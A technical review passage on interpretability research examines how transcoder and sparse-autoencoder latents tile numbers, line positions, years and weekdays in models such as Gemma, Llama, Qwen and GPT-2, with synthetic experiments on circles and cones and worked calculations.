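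A response with a period of 100 is harder to distinguish from a band. It completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so a neuron that fires on the upper half of the cycle could be active on a single stretch of about 50 numbers. Only tests on larger numbers could distinguish the two, and the start years in the greater-than studies also stop at 99.

Transcoders for the same layer of Llama reproduce these cycles. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 latents from a dictionary of 131,072 because their decoder directions pointed into the part of the activation space that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely resembled neurons lowered it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as by-products of incomplete training. But removing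 them along with the 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, which suggests that they do matter once the others are gone.

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) is about Gemma 2 2B latents for recent years, not for bands of integers in arithmetic.

### Counting characters in Gemma 3 4B

The closest thing to a set of integer bands in an open model involves the number of characters already in a line, which does not appear in the text. A model has to track this count to predict a line break. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and ran them through Gemma 3 4B. For each transcoder latent, they measured how often it fired at each position from 0 to 99.

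They report that latents at layer 20 tile the line, with peaks at different positions. Of the eight cleanest latents, seven each matched a single neuron that peaked at the same position and had a similar width. The bands are therefore already present in the model's own neurons and are not an artifact of the transcoder.

The dictionary can still add boundaries that the neurons lack. In layer 21, two latents resembled the same neuron, but their tuning curves were shifted relative to the neuron's, so one band in the model became two overlapping bands in the dictionary. Latents can also be narrower than the neurons they resemble. In layer 22, the typical latent that nearly copied a neuron fired about a third as often as that neuron.

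These curves come from thousands of passages, so they depend less on a single sentence than the greater-than heatmaps do. But Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only latents with a clear peak between positions 10 and 70 and a width of 8 to 35 characters. This filter excludes threshold latents, very wide bands and latents that peak near the start of a line, so it is unclear how much of the counting the remaining bands explain.

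## Tracing and altering latents for recent years

GPT-2 can complete "from the year 1711 to 17" by comparing two small numbers, without treating either as a date. To answer a question such as "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?", however, a model has to connect the year with something that happened in it. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song trace how Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B answer such questions, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They find latents in Gemma's later layers that each respond most strongly to one or two recent years and together cover 2015 to 2024. These latents also activate on mentions of people and events from those years, so some may respond to a topic in the news rather than to the period itself.

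### From dated questions to groups of latents

The questions come from ChronosAlign, a dataset that Govindan and colleagues built from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Each question has three versions. One names a year, one asks who "recently" won, and one gives no time. The main experiments cover 2020 to 2024, and the researchers traced only questions that the model answered with high confidence.

For each dated question, they drew a graph of the model's computation, using a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents active on each token, the transcoders' errors and the possible next tokens. The link from latent s to a later latent t has the weight

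aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how strongly its output drives the encoder of t on this prompt. The method holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it.

A latent can also affect the answer through other latents. To add up these effects, the method takes the absolute values of the weights and scales them so that the links into each node sum to 1. If A is the table of scaled weights, the total over paths of every length is

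B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a latent supplies 0.1 of the answer's input directly and 0.4 of the input to a second latent, which supplies 0.5 of the answer's input. The first latent's influence is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. Because of the absolute values, a latent that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

Each graph kept about 17,000 nodes. Govindan and colleagues then looked only at the tokens of the year and sorted the latents by set intersection. With Nᵢ for the set of latents in graph i, the groups are

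C(y) = the latents in every Nᵢ for year y

C = the latents in every Nᵢ for any year

In Gemma, C contains 31 latents, mostly in layers 4 to 7, with labels such as "years starting with the number 20". Govindan and colleagues call them common temporal features. For each single year, they also find about 40 latents common to that year's graphs. The formula for C(y) allows latents that also belong to neighboring years, so a latent tuned to 2020 through 2022 would appear in three groups. Counting each latent's memberships would give a rough tuning curve, but they don't report one.

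Their third class, chrono-semantic latents, consists of the latents for single years whose labels describe a subject instead of a date, such as "coronavirus pandemic" in layer 7 and "names of politicians and celebrities" in layer 4. Since labels on Neuronpedia can change, the researchers also give a numerical rule, which selects latents whose link weight in some year is at least 2.5 standard deviations from that year's average. This rule finds unusually strong links but does not test whether a latent is related to a subject or a period.

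The dated questions begin with the year, so at the last digit of 2020 Gemma has processed only "In 2020". A latent's activation at that digit is the same for every question about 2020, whether the question is about sport or politics. Comparing questions about one year can therefore test whether the latent still influences the answer when the topic changes, but it can't test whether the latent still fires.

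The 31 shared latents have a similar problem, because Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits and all five years start with 2, 0, 2. Activations on those three tokens are identical in every prompt, so a latent for the 2020s, or for the whole century, would look like one that responds to any year.

Results from a second dataset suggest that the shared latents have a limited range. When Govindan and colleagues altered them, the probability of the correct answer for the named year fell by 0.10 to 0.13 for questions about 2020 to 2022, by 0.07 for 2015 and by 0.05 for 2004. Gemma's accuracy before the change was similar for all these years, so the difference is probably not because questions about recent years are easier. Some of the "common" latents may be range-tuned, with ranges wider than the five years used to select them.

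### Latents that peak in one or two years

Three latents in Gemma's layer 14, numbered 1622, 9976 and 13483, have strong link weights that rise and fall at different points between 2015 and 2024. Their ranges overlap, as they would in a tiling with soft edges. But these curves are not tuning curves. A link weight is an activation multiplied by the strength of a connection, so it can rise because the latent fires more strongly or because later layers make more use of it.

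In an earlier paper, *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found "temporal heads", attention heads that a model needs for dated facts but not for undated ones. Govindan and colleagues applied the same approach and found such heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Gemma, but none in Qwen or Llama. Gemma's layer-14 MLP was also important for both dated and undated questions, and only the transcoder could divide it into latents.

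The researchers also measured activations directly. They asked Google's Gemini 3 for iconic people, places and events from each year between 2015 and 2024, ran each year's list through the model being studied, and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens. They did the same with undated items. In Gemma, each latent was most active on the lists for one or two neighboring years. This resembles the chronological order of people and events in GPT-2's dictionaries, but here the same latent fires on both the year and the names.

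The result would be stronger if the lists contained no dates. Event names often include a year, as in "2016 Summer Olympics", and Govindan and colleagues do not say whether they removed such names.

They report that the Gemma latents have zero activation on undated items. However, they rescaled each latent's averages before plotting them:

scaled value = (average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

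This formula always sets the lowest column to zero, even if the latent fires there. For example, averages of 0.50 on undated items, 0.52 on 2017 and 0.60 on 2020 become 0, 0.2 and 1. In the chart, undated items have the lowest average for these latents, which is some evidence that the latents respond to recent events. The chart does not show whether the latents were inactive on undated items, but the unscaled averages would.

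In Qwen, undated items produced the highest activations instead. Many of the important latents also have negative links, so Govindan and colleagues suggest that Qwen first represents all periods and then subtracts the ones it does not need, while Gemma builds up the right period by addition. Alternatively, the Qwen latents may not be specific to a period. A latent for famous names in general, for example, could also respond more to undated items than to any one year. The pattern in Llama is jagged, even though the researchers chose which latents to display partly because they resembled those in the other two models.

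### A period or a topic?

A latent for the years around 2020 should fire on anything from those years, whereas a latent for pandemics should fire on pandemics from any year. Four kinds of text that contain no year in digits would distinguish the two.

| Text about | Latent for the years around 2020 | Latent for pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Covid lockdowns | fires | fires |
| Joe Biden's election victory | fires | silent |
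| the Spanish flu | silent | fires |
| the first Moon landing | silent | silent |

Gemini's list for 2020 probably mixes items like those in the first two rows, and the researchers averaged over the whole list. The lists for 2015 to 2018 probably contain little about pandemics, so either latent would peak around 2020. The undated items would help tell the two latents apart only if they included pandemics. If they were everyday things, a latent for any kind of news would also respond weakly to them.

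The graphs contain better evidence, because the "coronavirus pandemic" latent belongs to a group for a single year. It therefore fires on the year's tokens, before any mention of disease, and cannot be just a detector for words about the pandemic. But Gemma may have learned to activate pandemic-related content whenever that year appears, and such a latent might still not fire on text about an election or a film from the same year.

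Because hardly anyone wrote about Covid before 2020, the topic and the period overlap so much in the training text that a dictionary could use one latent for both. Another Gemma latent, in layer 6, is labeled as relating to years and dates but also fires on "coronavirus" and "Edo period" (Japan, 1603 to 1868). It may respond to any expression that places a text in time, and is not tuned to recent years or to disease.

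A better control would keep the topic the same and change only the period. For example, researchers could measure each latent on the undated titles of the films that won the Oscar for best picture from 2000 to 2024. A period latent should fire on the winners from its years, while a pandemic latent should fire on none of them. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, apply the same principle to questions. They compare pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, and keep a pair only if the model answers both correctly.

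The opposite test would put words about the pandemic into text from another period. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on latents that seemed to respond to reasoning. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents fired. They also paraphrased passages that had activated the remaining latents, and could often stop them firing without changing the meaning. A latent for 2020 should not fire when "lockdown" is added to a story about the 1950s, but it should fire when an event of 2020 is described in unfamiliar words.

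Tests of year latents also need numbers that are not dates as a control. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in OLMo 2 7B, an open model, that affects whether the model continues "In [year] there" with a past or a future verb. In early layers, copying this direction from four-digit numbers that were not dates still changed the verb as predicted in more than 90% of cases. A latent that fires on "In 2020" might therefore also fire on "2,020 kilometers".

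The machine-written labels are weak evidence for either reading. Govindan and colleagues had to produce their own set for Llama and acknowledge that they did not test its accuracy. Latent 13483, one of the three with strong links in layer 14, has a label about stock markets and economic indicators, which does not explain why it would peak in any particular year.

Even an accurate label may not distinguish one latent from another. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents that experts had labeled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, and found that 82.1% shared a label with at least one other. A label can also fit the examples used to write it but fail on new ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight latents whose labels scored above 0.9 in automated tests, but which did not fire on any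 new text written to match those labels. For three of them, the way the new passages began may explain the failure.

### Reversing the shared latents

Govindan and colleagues altered latents to see whether Gemma's answers depend on them. If n is a latent's activation, their formula replaces it with

n′ = m(n + a)

They call one version of this "ablation", which usually means setting an activation to zero and would require m = 0. In Gemma they used a = 1 and m = −2, which turns an activation of 3 into −8. The latent then pushes the model away from the latent's decoder direction, more strongly than it originally pushed towards it. Applied as written, the formula also turns 0 into −2, so it affects tokens where the latent was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues also reverse latents instead of switching them off, but they multiply by −1, which leaves an inactive latent at zero.

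The researchers reversed the 31 shared latents on every token except the last two, and did the same with 31 random latents as a control. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's words match the expected ones.

| Year | No change | Shared latents reversed | Random latents reversed | "Recently" in place of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.736 | 0.514 |
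| 2021 | 0.914 | 0.379 | 0.828 | 0.477 |
| 2022 | 0.917 | 0.302 | 0.813 | 0.425 |
| 2023 | 0.925 | 0.357 | 0.803 | 0.487 |
| 2024 | 0.903 | 0.493 | 0.779 | 0.549 |

Altering the shared latents lowered F1 by 0.53 on average, while altering the random ones lowered it by 0.12. (An appendix gives slightly different scores for the shared latents, between 0.30 and 0.44.) Before the change, Gemma gave the answer for the named year a higher probability than the answer to the "recently" version. Altering the shared latents reversed this order in all five years, while altering the random ones made little difference. Accuracy on math and common-sense questions without dates did not fall.

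In Gemma, pushing against these latents mainly harms dated answers. But a reversed latent adds misleading information, which could do much more damage than removing the latent. In every year, F1 fell below the score for "recently" questions, so Gemma did worse than if it had ignored the date. A smaller test is more informative about whether Gemma relies on these latents, because it seems to have set latents to zero. Removing the five most important shared latents lowered F1 to between 0.56 and 0.67, which suggests that Gemma does rely on them, although this test had no random control.

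The case is weaker in the other two models. These are average F1 scores over the five years.

| Model | No change | Shared latents reversed | Random latents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

In Qwen, altering random latents did almost as much damage as altering the shared ones. Reversing the shared latents also lowered Qwen's F1 on math problems from 0.52 to 0.31, so the harm was not limited to dates. In Llama, altering random latents destroyed the answers almost completely. The Llama experiment used a = 0 and m = −1, which has no effect on inactive latents, so the random ones must have been active and important for something else.

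Part of the difference may come from the transcoders. The replacement score is the share of the influence on an answer that a graph traces back to the prompt through latents instead of errors. It averages 0.73 for Gemma, 0.60 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen.

The control latents should have been as active as the ones they were compared with. Niwa and colleagues matched their controls in a study of attention heads, choosing each random head from the same layer and with a contribution of similar size. Removing what the selected heads read from the subject of a question changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for the matched heads. A similar control would make the results for Gemma's shared latents much easier to interpret.

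Altering only the latents from layer 12 upwards lowered Gemma's F1 to between 0.44 and 0.68. This is the most direct test of the latents that peak in one or two years, and it suggests that they contribute to dated answers. Govindan and colleagues report no random control for this test either.

### Amplifying the latents for one year

If the latents for 2020 represent that year, raising them should make a model answer a "recently" question as if it were about 2020. Govindan and colleagues raised the roughly 40 latents for each year by adding a = 1 to the activation and multiplying the result by m = 5, which turns 3 into 20. Gemma's F1 rose from 0.02–0.09 to 0.09–0.21, compared with 0.15–0.42 when the question named the year. Depending on the year, amplification produced between a fifth and three fifths of the improvement that came from naming the year.

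In the detailed results for Gemma, the probability of the right answer for the target year rose by 0.02 to 0.09. The main text gives a smaller range of 0.002 to 0.011, which is closer to the results for Qwen. F1 hardly changed in Qwen and fell for all five years in Llama.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the weak effect. They amplified the latents on almost every token, although the year normally appears in one place. They left the word "recently" in the question. They also did not change attention, which has to carry the year to the tokens where the model uses it.

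Experiments by Niwa and colleagues suggest a further reason. In a prompt such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year changes the model's activation on the player's name. In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers copied the activation on the subject's last token from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, which restored 24% to 38% of the difference between the two answers. Adding only the average change between those years, calculated from other subjects, restored at most 10%. Most of the year's effect on that token is therefore specific to the subject, and amplifying the same 40 latents for every question cannot reproduce it.

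"Recently" may also be hard to override because it depends on what the model treats as the present. van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a new current year in the prompt changed the year models reported in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. An intervention can therefore change the date a model uses in one task without changing it in another.

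Two follow-up tests used only later chrono-semantic latents, from layer 12 upwards. Setting the latents for the target year to their usual activations gave an average F1 of 0.18, about the same as multiplying all 40 latents by five. A few later latents at normal strength therefore seem to carry as much usable information about the year as the full 40. Adding the latents for the target year while subtracting those for an unwanted year gave a lower average F1 of 0.12. If neighboring years share range-tuned latents, subtracting one year would remove part of the other. Steering along the year manifold avoids this problem because it moves the whole activation at once.

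## Dictionaries trained on shapes known in advance

Nobody knows the true shape of the year manifold in a language model, so researchers can't check a latent's boundaries against it. Synthetic experiments avoid this problem by starting with a known shape, such as a circle. Researchers generate points on the shape, train a dictionary on them, and compare the latents with the shape. The results show what a dictionary does to a curve that has no natural divisions, but they apply to language models only if real manifolds resemble the synthetic ones.

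### Latents on a circle

Engels and colleagues trained two small dictionaries on points spread evenly around a circle. One had 2 latents, and both fired on every point. The other had 10 latents, whose decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of them fired on each point. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) compared dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents, using the plain encoder and the usual penalty on activity. In larger dictionaries, each latent fired on a shorter arc. Adding latents lowered the loss only slightly, but the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of them.

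A hand calculation, offered here as an illustration, shows where the saving comes from. Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with n evenly spaced decoder directions and an angle Δ = 2π/n between neighbors. Suppose an ideal encoder activates only the two directions on either side of each point. If the point lies at angle φ from one of them, these activations rebuild it exactly:

z₁ = sin(Δ − φ) / sin Δ and z₂ = sin φ / sin Δ

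The penalty depends on their sum, which averages (n/π) tan(π/n) over the circle.

| Latents | Angle between neighbors | Arc on which each latent fires | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 1.006 |

The total can never fall below 1, because arrows that add up to an arrow of length 1 must have a combined length of at least 1. Two arrows at a wide angle partly cancel, so their combined length has to be greater, and finer tiling reduces this excess. Most of the reduction comes from the first few added latents. With λ = 0.1, going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.105, while going from 8 to 24 lowers it only to 0.101.

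A real encoder does slightly worse than this. With four latents, a plain encoder can compute the ideal activations, which are max(0, cos θ), max(0, sin θ) and their mirror images. With more than four, the ideal tuning curve has a sharp corner at its peak, but a plain encoder can only produce a rounded one.

### Why the boundaries can fall anywhere

In this ideal solution, the strongest latent changes exactly halfway between two neighboring directions. Rotating every encoder and decoder direction by the same angle gives each point on the circle the loss that another point had before. The average loss over an evenly sampled circle stays the same, so training does not favor any rotation. The positions of these boundaries therefore depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. Engels and colleagues make a similar point about their ten-latent dictionary, which had no natural choice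 of directions.

Suppose the years of the twentieth century were spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6° apart, and were all equally common. Ten latents would produce boundaries ten years apart. These could fall at the turn of each decade, but the loss would be the same if they fell in 1904, 1914, 1924 and so on. Latents about ten years wide are therefore no evidence that a model groups years by decade. If the boundaries kept falling at the turn of a decade in dictionaries trained from different starting weights, there would need to be some other explanation.

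The argument depends on perfect symmetry, which real years lack. Some years appear in text far more often than others, and a line or helix has two ends, which limit where the first and last latents can go. So the calculation shows that a dictionary can create boundaries with no counterpart in the data, but not that the boundaries between real year latents arise this way.

Bhalla and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared their Llama dictionaries using optimal transport, which pairs the members of two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Decoder directions matched poorly between dictionaries, but activations on the points of a known manifold matched well. They conclude that dictionaries agree on the geometry but not on individual latents. However, the dictionaries differed in design as well as in starting weights, and the comparison does not show whether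 their boundaries fall in the same places.

### A finer circle or a new concept

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so tiling one circle more finely leaves fewer for everything else. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a budget problem. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and its loss per occurrence is Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents, the best dictionary of N latents minimizes

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

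If each latent serves a single concept and different concepts occupy perpendicular directions, a concept that is simply present or absent has a loss per occurrence of 1 without a latent and λ with one. At λ = 0.1, the first latent therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per occurrence, and further latents don't reduce it any more.

By the hand calculation, each latent added in going from 8 to 24 on the circle saves about 0.0003 per occurrence. The finer tiling is therefore worthwhile only if the quantity on the circle occurs about 3,000 times as often as the concepts the dictionary would otherwise learn. In GPT-2, latents for single weekdays together fire on roughly 0.15% of tokens. A quantity that common would justify using 24 latents instead of learning concepts that appear less than once in 2 million tokens.

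For some shapes, the loss keeps falling for much longer as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues found that hollow spheres in higher dimensions could take at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. They also simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which the most common concept was a manifold of this sort, and it learned only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries.

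If a dictionary tiles a manifold finely, many of its decoder directions should be nearly identical. On a circle, neighboring directions reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 once there are about 26 of them. Michaud and colleagues looked for latents with such close neighbors in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and found few. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100. In the one they examined further, the close neighbor of each such latent never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the dictionary had begun to tile a manifold of digits or letters during training and then lost some of the tiles. This check would miss a coarse tiling, such as seven evenly spaced weekday latents, whose neighbors have a similarity of 0.62.

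### Points at different distances from the center

Tiling largely stopped when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the center, from 0.5 to 2. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle in a plane. They suggest the dictionary then has one latent for each direction along each axis (right, left, up and down in the plane). JumpReLU dictionaries behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider these results the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds use up a dictionary's latents, because concepts in real models also vary in strength.

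The plain encoder helps explain the result, because a latent needs a negative bias to fire on a short arc, and the arc's width then depends on the distance r from the center. With a bias of −0.7, a latent fires when r cos φ > 0.7, where φ is the angle from the latent's direction. It fires within 46° of that direction at r = 1, within 70° at r = 2, and never at r = 0.5.

With a bias of zero, the arc covers half the circle at every distance. If n is even and at least 4, n evenly spaced latents with activations (4/n) max(0, r cos φᵢ), where φᵢ is the angle from latent i's direction, reconstruct every point exactly. Their total activation averages 1.273r for any such n, so using 24 latents instead of four doesn't reduce it.

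Four latents still divide the circle, because a different one is strongest in each quarter. But their tuning curves are so wide that, on a circle that held a century, each latent would fire on about 50 years. The boundaries would be as free to rotate as before.

### Forty-eight shapes at once

A language model represents many things on the same token, and data from a single circle does not reproduce this. Bhalla and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 48 shapes, with six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each helix made three full turns, and the six climbed at different rates. Every shape had the same average size and a random orientation in 128-dimensional space. Each training example was the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen shapes, with points spread evenly over each shape's coordinates.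 The researchers trained top-k dictionaries with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25.

Bhalla and colleagues report three regimes. The dictionaries shatter the shapes at the lowest k, capture them near k = 4, and dilute them as k rises further. The share of a shape that a few latents can rebuild is highest in the capture regime.

At low k, unrelated shapes share latents, so one latent might fire on part of a helix and part of a sphere. "Shattering", the paper's word for a clean tiling, is a misleading name for this. The benchmark therefore does not show that a small budget leads to clean tiling.

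The capture regime is also less clear than it sounds, because an exact reconstruction generally needs one active latent per dimension. The shapes have one to four dimensions each, 2.6 on average, so four shapes would need about ten active latents. At k = 4, the dictionary has only one active latent per shape on average, so it cannot be reconstructing all four accurately, even if its score is the best of those tested. The couplings between latents matched the true shapes most clearly at k of about 8 to 16, which fits the dimension count better.

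By the same count, a dictionary with k = 25 has more than twice as many active latents as it needs, and it can use the extra latents to represent the same content several times. Extra latents might also contribute to the dilution in Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody knows how many active latents an average Llama token requires.

The benchmark complements the circle experiments, which varied the total number of latents instead of the number active at once. But Bhalla and colleagues do not report where boundaries fell on any shape, and they average their measure of how widely each latent fires across all eight types. Separate results for helices would be the most relevant to years. Comparing the disks with the circles would show whether top-k dictionaries stop tiling under the same conditions as the plain ones, because points on a disk vary in their distance from the center.

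### Why calendar latents might tile a cone

The result for varying distances is hard to reconcile with the calendar latents in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues describe their clusters as cones, with points at varying distances from the center. If cones behaved like the synthetic points, a dictionary should learn only a few latents, each covering half the circle. But the 2024 catalogue *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* includes latents for single weekdays and for fairly short ranges of years.

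Part of the conflict may come from the plots behind the cone description. They show points rebuilt from a single latent, which always spread along a ray, while the original activations might vary less. Researchers have tested only two of the several other possible explanations, and they tested neither on years.

Calendar values are discrete, unlike points on a synthetic circle, so a dictionary could learn each day of the week as a separate concept. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL represent anything between the days. When they moved the activation around the weekday circle at layer 2, later layers changed little near each day and a lot between days. They also collected about 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, and swapped in the other six days to remove the influence of the preceding words.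 This left seven separate clusters.

Gupta and colleagues' results also weaken the earlier evidence that the circle represents the time of day. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighboring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts to clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

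This supports treating the weekdays as seven spokes, but a plain encoder may still fail to separate them. In a plane, it can isolate Monday only if the shortest Monday activation projects further along Monday's direction than the longest Tuesday activation. Since the cosine of the angle between the two days is 0.62, the longest activation can be at most 1.6 times as long as the shortest. The synthetic points' distances from the center varied by a factor of four, but those of real weekdays may vary less. When Gupta and colleagues changed prompts from naming one day with certainty to giving two days equal weight, the average distance fell by 21% to 27%, a factor of about 1.3. Discrete values combined with a modest range of distances could explain the single-day latents, although nobody has trained dictionaries on points with such a range.

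Years are a harder case. Neighboring years on a century-long circle would be 3.6° apart, with a cosine of 0.998, so even tiny differences in distance from the center would blur the edge of a range in a plane. If each year had its own spoke, we would also expect single-year latents. Ranges could still appear if a dictionary had too few latents to give each year its own, as the smaller GPT-2 dictionaries suggest.

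The encoder's design might also matter, since top-k latents compete by angle, not distance. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and others further out. They scored how well the best latents matched a single cluster, with 1 as a perfect match. Plain and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one that no straight line could separate from the rest. Top-k latents scored about the same on both, but not very high on either. Competition by angle therefore helps only partly, and the test used clusters, not a cone. Nor can it explain the year circle in GPT-2, because that dictionary has a plain encoder.

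Real manifolds may also occupy more dimensions than a cone. At two latents per dimension, the nine functions that describe integers in GPT-J would allow 18 latents before the loss levelled off. Michaud and colleagues say their result might not hold for curves that ripple through many dimensions, but they did not test this.

The most promising explanation is that a cone differs from a ring of varying width. On a cone, the strength s has an axis of its own, which Engels and colleagues saw as the first principal component. In suitable units, a point is

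x = s(1, cos θ, sin θ)

Give a latent the encoder direction w = (−0.7, cos θ₀, sin θ₀) and no bias. Its input is then

w · x = s(cos(θ − θ₀) − 0.7)

The latent fires within 46° of θ₀ at every strength s, because the extra axis acts as a bias that grows with s. A plain encoder can therefore tile a cone as finely as a hollow circle, for both years and weekdays. The points in the synthetic experiment did not have this extra axis.

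This is only a calculation, and nobody appears to have trained a dictionary on a cone. A simple test would be to generate points on cones with and without the extra axis, using either continuous angles or 100 separate ones, then train a dictionary on them and count how many latents it uses before the loss levels off.

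## Do the boundaries follow the model's own representation?

Nothing determines where the boundaries between a dictionary's latents fall on an evenly sampled circle. Among real years, any of three things could: writers mention some years far more often than others, tokenizers split years into pieces, and a model may place 1945 and 1946 further apart than 1955 and 1956. Each would produce a different pattern of boundaries.

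| A boundary could follow | Boundaries between year latents would fall | They should move with |
|---|---|---|
| jumps in the model's activations | where the average activations of neighboring years are furthest apart | a different model or layer |
| decades and centuries | between years ending in 9 and 0 | little, if the text uses decimal dates |
| tokens | where a year's first token changes | a different tokenizer |
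| frequency in text | close together among common years, far apart among rare ones | different training text |
| nothing stable | anywhere | new random starting weights |

A dictionary receives only activations, not dates or tokens, so decades and tokens can move a boundary only by shaping the activations. Frequency can affect how the model arranges years, but it can also affect the dictionary directly, because common years contribute more to its training loss. It therefore helps to check whether the activations jump at all before asking what causes any jumps.

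### Step lengths on a line, a helix and a set of digits

Researchers often study year geometry with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a quantity. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, averaged activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 over several date formats and fitted a probe to predict the year. They also tested 20 models on 15,000 questions about dates and times in five languages. In languages with plenty of training text, the probe's R² was a better predictor of a model's accuracy than how its tokenizer split the dates.

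However, a linear probe can have a high R² even if the model's representation jumps between decades. Suppose the years from 1900 to 1999 lie on a straight line, with steps of length 1 within each decade and a step of length 6 from the last year of each decade to the first year of the next. The best linear prediction of the year from its position on this line still has an R² of 0.999.

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to integers has no such jumps. Let α be the distance moved along the straight part for each unit, and r_T the radius of the cycle with period T. If the parts are perpendicular, which is roughly what they found for the cycles, the step from a to a + 1 satisfies

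‖x(a + 1) − x(a)‖² = α² + Σ 4r_T² sin²(π/T)

The number a does not appear on the right-hand side, so every step has the same length. The ten-year cycle moves a tenth of a turn from 1989 to 1990, just as it does from 1988 to 1989. A cycle with period ten is therefore not evidence of a break between decades.

A model that represented each digit separately would have breaks in its representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that Levy and Geva modeled numbers as circles in base 10. As an illustration, each digit of a year could have its own circle of radius 1, with ten evenly spaced positions.

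| Step | Digits that change | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 1988 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1989 to 1990 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 1899 to 1900 | 3 | 1.07 |
| 1999 to 2000 | 4 | 1.24 |

Both models include a cycle with period ten, but only the second gives a dictionary a reason to put boundaries at decade edges.

Real activations have at least one break of this kind, the jump at 100 in GPT-J's first principal component. It involves neither a dictionary nor a change in the number of tokens, so it comes from the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that below 100, the distance from a one-digit number to nearby larger numbers grows about linearly. If a dictionary for GPT-J has range-tuned latents for integers, the gap between 99 and 100 is the obvious place to check whether a latent's boundary follows the model's own representation.

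### Geometry from text statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why years lie along a curve in the first place. They start from word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The embeddings approximately reproduce the table

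Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

in the sense that the product wᵢ · wⱼ of two embedding vectors is close to Mᵢⱼ.

In 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, the value of M for a pair of years depended mainly on the interval between them and fell off roughly as exp(−|i − j|/σ), where the constant σ sets the rate of decay. From this, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve whose principal components are waves of increasing frequency. The lowest-frequency waves contribute most, so a plot of the first two components is a smooth arc. The predicted shape closely matched both the word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

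The distance between two years follows directly:

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = 2 − 2exp(−|i − j|/σ)

This again depends only on the interval. If that were true of all years in text, neighboring years would be equally far apart throughout the timeline, and the model's representation would have no natural place for a dictionary to put a boundary.

The same regularity is evidence against strong grouping by decade. If people wrote about the 1960s as a unit, 1969 would appear with 1968 much more often than with 1970, and M would not depend on the interval alone. But the fit is only approximate, so there could still be a weak decade effect. The data also come from an encyclopedia, and other kinds of text may refer to decades more often.

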